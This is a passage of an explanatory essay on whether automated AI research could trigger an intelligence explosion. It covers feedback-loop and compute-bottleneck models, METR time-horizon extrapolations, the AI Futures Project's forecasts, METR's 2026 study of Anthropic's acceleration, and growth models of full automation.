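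The uncertainty is large, however. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. Under one probability distribution that Li and colleagues tried, there is a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, there is still a 15% chance that the singularity is more than five years away.

The data also have known faults. Ho and Whitfill counted the different people who had published papers in a subfield. If neighbouring subfields also contributed, and grew at a different rate, the estimate is off. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. For instance, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small ones. Chan and colleagues expect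 this misattribution to bias r upward. It may also explain the average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. λ was supposed to capture duplicated work, which would push it below 1.

Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the feedback loop look weaker than it is. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's main training run, such as better fine-tuning and tools. The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, but a great many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If AI systems become brilliant as well as numerous, the effective workforce grows more than the equation implies.

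Even a perfect estimate would have to be extrapolated far beyond the data, because economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year and an intelligence explosion would involve much higher rates. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

### Computing power for experiments

Even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and experiments already use most research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

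Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Economists often use a formula in which research output depends on labour, L, and computing power, K:

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ (rho) is negative, each input limits the usefulness of the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and output approaches K × (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that is 2^5, or 32 times the output when L and K were equal. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure, a factor of around 30, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That limit rules out a singularity but allows the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. With ρ at −1, output can only double.

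Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but the answer depended on the model. In one version, labour easily replaced computing power. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, labour could hardly replace it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion would be impossible in the second case. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion, and developers would use the freed computing power to train larger models that need larger experiments.

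Ho and Whitfill's article also gives a lower estimate of r. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, extra labour alone counts for only one third as much. That cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1, so growth in the model would fade instead of accelerating.

Researchers can already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better. They might also find improvements that need few experiments, or choose their experiments more carefully. All of this would help the feedback loop, but it may not be enough. AI companies could measure how well labour replaces computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would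 make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Data could limit progress in a similar way. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and learn from automatic checks of its answers. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the model improved. Biology has fewer such checks because results often require slow, expensive laboratory work.

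### Tasks that are hard to automate

If AI does 90% of the work in a project instantly but people must still do the other 10% at the old speed, the project goes only ten times faster. If the human share falls to 1%, it can go up to a hundred times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether better AI also takes over new tasks or only does its present ones faster.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of research. Gains in efficiency give developers more AI labour for each unit of computing power, and gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that only humans can do limit how much efficiency gains alone can speed up research. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so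 a favourable result would not settle the previous question.

Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others showing that fast enough automation could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. This evidence is indirect, because that work covers both software and hardware and shows only what could happen in principle. Researchers lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

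Partial automation could also produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts. Suppose each part accounts for half of the total computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computation for that part, the total would fall by only half. Some individual improvements have similarly low limits. For example, if a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed.

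This makes early evidence hard to interpret. A post on *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that experiments in the next year or two will involve AI systems that cannot yet carry out the whole research process. Such systems would show diminishing returns even if a later system that can do all of it would not. The argument is reasonable, but it would let people dismiss any disappointing result as premature. A fairer test would be whether each new model gets further before its gains run out, which would mean that the human share of the work is shrinking.

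### Training runs and other slow steps

Training runs at the frontier can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far this would slow automated research. Li and colleagues model a delay by making the difficulty of finding new ideas depend on today's software and the size of the AI workforce depend on the software of some months ago, because an improvement has to be deployed before it can do research. In their model, any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, whatever the value of r.

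If r is above 1, growth still becomes very fast. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r during each delay. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had gone through 20 doublings by some late date, it would have gone through about 40 in total roughly six months later.

The delay matters much sooner than this long-run result suggests. Stepping the delayed equation forward with the same constants gives a tenfold pace after roughly three to four years, depending on how fast AI was improving just before the start. Without the three-month delay, it took about 17 months, so the delay at least doubles the time in this model.

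The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that every improvement is held back for the full three months. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without repeating its main training run, and they can deploy many software improvements within days. More efficient training would also shorten the time a system needs to reach a given level of ability. But developers have often used efficiency gains to train more capable models instead of finishing sooner, and it is unclear how much progress the quicker methods can produce on their own. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

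### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The equations above assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present, when people and AI systems do research together. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition follows one trip around the loop:

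(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

If the product is above 1, an improvement in AI leads to a further improvement larger than the first. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

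They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from past models that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

No company has published a direct measurement of that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains and human work is only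 one input to research.

At 9%, each extra point of capability eventually leads to about 0.6 more. Those lead to about 0.35 more, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points including the first. On these numbers, the loop more than doubles the effect of adding researchers and chips, but it would fade if no more were added. Faster AI progress alone therefore doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

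This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

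The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is probably increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence the same way, and add that such an acceleration is necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group say that the calibration is very loose and that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming. To improve the calibration, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems, but the companies have published almost nothing about the last of these.

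## How forecasters date the acceleration

Outsiders lack the data to calibrate the feedback loop's equations, so forecasters mostly date the acceleration from things they can observe, such as test results, staff surveys and revenue. They extend a trend until it reaches a milestone. The date depends as much on the milestone they choose as on the trend's speed.

### Extrapolating time horizons

The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of mostly software tasks and rated each task by how long a human expert needs to do it, from about a second to many hours. The headline figures give the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

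If H is today's horizon, H* the target and d the doubling time, then

time left = d × log₂(H*/H)

The Decoder reports horizons of an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a year later. The horizon therefore doubled three times in 12 months, or once every four months, compared with about every seven months in the older trend. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

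| Target horizon (50% success) | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| One working year | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Three working years | 9.0 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |

The required success rate matters about as much as the doubling time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If this gap of 3.4 doublings persists, requiring 80% success on year-long tasks moves a forecast of mid-2028 to autumn 2029, and a forecast of mid-2030 to mid-2032.

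METR is also running out of hard tasks for its measurements. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper limit of what its tests could measure.

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care put into the tasks but considers the premise flawed. He doubts that the time an expert needs is a sensible scale for what a model can do, and he objects to applying a trend in software tasks to intellectual work in general. The first objection is weaker than it looks for forecasting, because a crude scale can still support a steady trend, but the second is more serious. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts but otherwise revealed little about when AI could replace most workers.

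*METR Time Horizons*, a post that put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the tests will reach their ceiling without AI becoming generally capable, the fast pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, or AI is on course for general capability in the late 2020s. Forecasters who accept the same trend line can therefore disagree by decades.

### The AI Futures Model

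The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates factors that could speed up or slow the trend. Growth in computing power could slow as chips, money or energy run short. Automating AI research could speed up progress, and each doubling of the horizon might get easier as horizons lengthen. The model's inputs include computing power, research staff and guesses about how much AI helps researchers. The simulation runs many times with different values drawn from each forecaster's ranges, and it produces a spread of dates for each milestone.

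In the first stage, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, and the stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI research no longer needs people, and AI improves itself. In some runs AI then far surpasses human ability within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power arrives.

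The model's date for the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) such a system requires. Nobody can measure this requirement, so the forecasters infer it from an anchor, which was originally the time horizon. But they did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two more anchors, revenue and coding speed-up. The second is now their favourite. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the speed-up minus 1:

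time left = d × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Here U is the present speed-up and U* is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The target speed-up is easier to guess than a target time horizon, but the present speed-up is poorly known. A METR experiment found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. In its February 2026 update, METR called the newer data unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, which probably biased the result downward. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4 on average. METR had concerns about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and in a May 2026 review it criticised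 Anthropic's use of that survey because of its small sample and question framing. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a present speed-up of 4 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder to September 2027, and one of 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

The doubling time is based on the same surveys. Anthropic's staff had reported that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who expected slower growth. The trend holds if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, but not if their enthusiasm has grown as the models improved.

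Revenue is the crudest of the three anchors. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had combined revenue of around $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate they would take in $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off long before reaching that size. In August all three anchors led to similar dates for the Automated Coder, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the inputs to all three.

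### Scenarios, surveys and markets

A narrative scenario such as *AI 2027* turns a forecast into a dated sequence of events. The ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI may destroy humanity, attracted most of the attention, but the early chapters are more useful for forecasting because people can check them. The forecasters divide actual progress by the progress in the story. In April 2026 they judged events to be moving about 65% as fast as in the story, and in August 70–90%.

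Surveys collect forecasts from many people, who need not share a model or explain their reasoning. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed greatly when the survey asked for the year when AGI would reach a given probability, rather than its probability by a given year. These questions are equivalent, so many respondents probably had no settled forecast.

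Forecasting platforms update continuously and keep records of who was right. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. But each question needs a precise rule for deciding the answer, and that rule may not match what readers mean by AGI.

### Five forecasts in nineteen months

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | What moved it |
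|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) | First published model |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | Less help assumed from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Nov. 2027 (Kokotajlo), Jan. 2029 (Halstead), Jan. 2030 (Lifland) | New anchors, slightly faster progress |
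| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all) | METR's study of Anthropic |

The first revision moved the forecast back by three to five years, mostly because the forecasters' rebuilt model assumed that AI would speed up research much less before it could do all the coding. Events had little effect on the revision.

The April 2026 revision relied on both evidence and judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted METR's revised tests and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

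By August the medians had moved only a little further, but both forecasters were very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November revision is larger than it looks in the table, because the milestone also changed. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes after an Automated Coder in the model. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of one before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a comment of his that Zvi quotes.

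### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published its study on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work as equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, with some 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

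METR's figure of 1.9 comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. This range is wider than the 95% confidence interval, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of method. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

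Dating the acceleration depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi notes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Todd had warned in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR used its access to test that explanation for the wider trend and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

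The overall conclusion was a judgement by the METR staff on the project. Most thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster growth began. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the informal staff polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

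METR listed reasons the acceleration could be smaller or larger than estimated. It could be smaller because the index favours tasks that a machine can check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could raise them again. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

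METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic's redactions removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that the public version also lacks the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Even with full access, METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who rely on the 80% figure have to trust METR's judgement.

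### From twice the pace to 2027

The AI Futures Project translated METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The calculation starts with an overall figure of 1.9 and adds roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original 1. If the true overall figure were 1.3, the same calculation would give only 1.24.

Cotra explains why speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or 2 would take a much larger increase in research labour. Capability depends on computing power and better algorithms, and only algorithms respond directly to faster research. To double the overall pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed two thirds. Research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the speedup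 in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration, Cotra assumes that algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because her calculation assumes METR's doubling and METR distrusts the polls. Kwa (2026) instead starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

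Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher by extrapolating three trends. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs pointed to late 2027, and the trend in staff-reported productivity pointed to mid-2028. The case for 2027 requires the recent pace to last another year and progress on tests to carry over into research taste. None of the extrapolations includes a further speedup from automation, so the case doesn't require an intelligence explosion to be under way.

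The full model gave the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when forecasters kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because the remaining histories grew more slowly.

This filtering is somewhat suspect, because in August even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either the speed-up is real, the observation is wrong, or the model is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting what it did if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the probability that the speed-up is real rises only to 25%. If the chance of a false report is 2%, it rises to about 63%, whereas filtering treats the speed-up as certain. The forecasters considered what could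 be wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusion, and to their credit, they did not simply adopt the February date.

All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition matters more than it did a year ago, because in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work.

### Why others give later dates

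Anthropic was more cautious than METR in its own reports. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of about 1.7.

Timing explains part of the difference, because METR's higher figure included newer internal models. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August document already had a central estimate just below 2, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A sentence that is true of 1.97 can still mislead readers, and METR said the public report understated the acceleration.

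The two organisations also answered slightly different questions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, and requires that AI plausibly be the cause. METR compared the present with an average over March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, progress could be twice METR's baseline without being twice Anthropic's. Cotra still thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In a separate review, METR found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's filing for its share sale says only that it "may imminently meet" the definition.

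Zvi largely accepts METR's finding but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reasons that past observations are noisy and that small differences in an accelerating trend can shift a date by a lot. He also thinks many people revised their forecasts too sharply in November because they had ignored what the companies had been saying for months. Naam questions whether the tests track ordinary work at all. If the slower growth he found on OpenAI's internal tasks is typical, extrapolations from benchmarks will give dates that are too early, whichever doubling time they use.

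The 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites gives by far the latest dates. Its median is 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, so the choice of definition can move a forecast much further than any dispute over METR's data.

Definitions probably explain less of the 20-year gap between 2027 and 2047. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel only at AI research, but the AI Futures Project also forecasts a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028. By the group's estimate, the harder milestone would come perhaps a year later, so much of the remaining gap is a disagreement about the speed of progress. A forecaster who expects AI to master research long before law or management would attribute more of the gap to definitions. Timing also matters, because the academics answered three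 years before METR's study.

### How earlier forecasts have scored

Forecasters have predicted AGI both too early and too late, and some have made both errors. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a similar method and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers their forecasts impressive for the time, though it is too early to judge their accuracy.

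More recent forecasts based on computing power have tended to underestimate how fast it would grow. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040 with the settings he chose, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with updated data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Better forecasts of these inputs would have moved the date by a decade without any change to the theory.

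METR's study surprised specialists. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The AI Futures Project's record is harder to grade, because its forecasts have been both too early and too late by its own later estimates. In December 2025 Lifland wrote that he had been right to distrust the group's first model, which dated the superhuman coder to December 2028 when his own median was 2030. Eleven months later he expected the harder milestone in 2027. As recently as August, events were behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but in November the group calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it. The August comparison covered a range of predictions, while the November one used a single quantity that METR estimated at a single company.

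## How faster AI turns into faster economic growth

Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, world output will grow faster only if AI systems also take over much of the economy's ordinary work, or make discoveries that other industries can use. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and electricity, modern chemistry and computers left that rate almost unchanged. Some economists think AI could change it because AI might replace workers altogether. An economy could then buy more labour just as it now buys more machines.

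### Machines that bring their own workers

At present, investment alone can't sustain growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why with the example of a world that keeps making laptops and handing them out. The first laptops make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the new ones. If AI could do the work of both the laptop and its user, new machines wouldn't need people to operate them, and extra investment would keep raising output.

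Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, write the extreme case as

Y = A × K + B × L

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are the productivity of each. Machines and people are perfect substitutes here. Once there are enough machines, the human term hardly matters and output is proportional to capital, Y = A × K. If people invest a share s of output, and a share w of the machines wears out each year, then

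growth rate = s × A − w

Nothing on the right-hand side shrinks as machines accumulate, so growth doesn't fade, but it isn't necessarily fast. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces a third of its own value in a year, the economy grows by 3.3%. If it produces its full value, the economy grows by 20%. At these rates of investment and wear, even full automation leads to explosive growth only if machines produce at least 1.4 times their value in a year. If engineers also keep improving the machines, A rises and growth becomes super-exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

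Erdil and Besiroglu express this condition as a price. In one of their models, technology never improves, and the economy spends its savings on ordinary capital and AI workers. Output grows by more than 30% a year if the AI system that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that the system would also cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

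The condition is therefore only just met, and it could easily fail. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. If chips lose about 30% of their value each year, people would have to save 40% of output instead of 20%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that a surge in demand would cause. But the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in roughly eight years.

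Doubling the human population might double output but leave income per person unchanged. AI workers, by contrast, don't add to the number of consumers, so output can grow explosively only if each person consumes or invests far more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would be harder if AI did little to speed up research, but they argue that lifting everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

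### Adding ideas

Research gives the loop a second source of growth. Let output be

Y = A × K^γ

where A is now the level of technology, K covers everything that investment can buy, and γ (gamma) is the number of doublings of output that follow from one doubling of K. If investment can buy AI workers as well as factories, γ should be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and its workforce would double output. Nobody has to copy the technology, since any number of factories can use the same design.

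As in the equations for AI research, r is the number of doublings of technology that each doubling of research effort eventually supports. When output pays for both machines and automated research, doubling them raises output by γ doublings directly and by r more through better technology. Growth accelerates if

γ + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the US economy as a whole, far below the threshold of 1 that AI software has to reach on its own when computing power is fixed. In the wider economy, investment in machines also contributes, so γ only has to exceed 0.68 for r and γ to add up to more than 1. Today money can't create more people, so γ is just the return on ordinary capital, about 0.35. The sum is 0.67, which fits an economy whose growth isn't accelerating. With AI workers, the sum could approach 1.32.

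Land and other natural resources lower γ a little, because investment can't produce more of them. Trammell and Korinek estimate that these resources account for less than 5% of output. If the share is exactly 5% and technology improves at a steady 1% a year, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20%, where it stays. If AI also does the research, γ + r is still about 1.27, and growth accelerates.

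Physical limits must eventually stop this growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the available land and sunlight would let output grow at least a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year. The time needed to build power plants and factories could hold growth back much sooner.

### When most tasks become instantaneous

These models assume that machines can do everything. Suppose instead that a firm employs 100 people on five tasks, 20 on each, and needs all five to make its product. AI then makes four of the tasks instantaneous. If the 80 displaced workers can't do the fifth task, the firm makes no more than before, because the other 20 still work at the old speed. If all 80 retrain, 100 people work on the fifth task instead of 20, and output rises fivefold but no further, however fast the AI becomes.

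This example is stricter than most real production, in which plenty of one thing partly makes up for a shortage of another. A hospital with instant paperwork, for instance, may need fewer hours of nursing per patient. Economists describe this with the same ρ that measured how well research labour replaces computing power. The more negative ρ is, the more the tasks limit each other. If f is the share of tasks that people still do, and AI supplies unlimited work on the rest, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula multiplies output by

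f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The formula assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the result by 1/f. When f is 20%, that factor is 5, so the result would be one-fifth as large if the workers stayed idle.

| How far tasks can replace each other | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 5 |
| ρ = −2 | 2.2 | 11 |
| ρ = −1 | 5 | 25 |
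| ρ = −0.65 | 12 | 59 |

A fivefold gain can therefore come from either rigid tasks with perfect retraining or more flexible tasks with no retraining. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates for capital and labour that put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would favour the lower rows. But those estimates come from an economy in which machines took over a few tasks at a time, and they may not hold when 80% of tasks change at once. The assumption of unlimited AI work also inflates the gains. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

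These are one-off gains, so how fast output grows depends on how long automation takes. A fivefold rise within six years would mean growth of 31% a year, enough to count as explosive, but over 20 years it would mean only 8%. Even if tasks are automated at a steady pace, growth can look unremarkable for years and then surge as AI automates the last few. With ρ at −1, for example, automating half of the last fifth of tasks would raise output from 25 times its original level to 100 times.

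### Projections from almost nothing to 18% a year

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) compares two projections. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. In scenarios by Korinek and Don Suh, growth reaches 18% a year. Shenk calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07% a year, so the gap is about 250-fold. After a decade of 18% growth, output would be about five times as large.

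Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and simple steps, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He argues that AI can only imitate average human performance on hard tasks and will affect no more than about 5% of output. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as developers add computing power and data.

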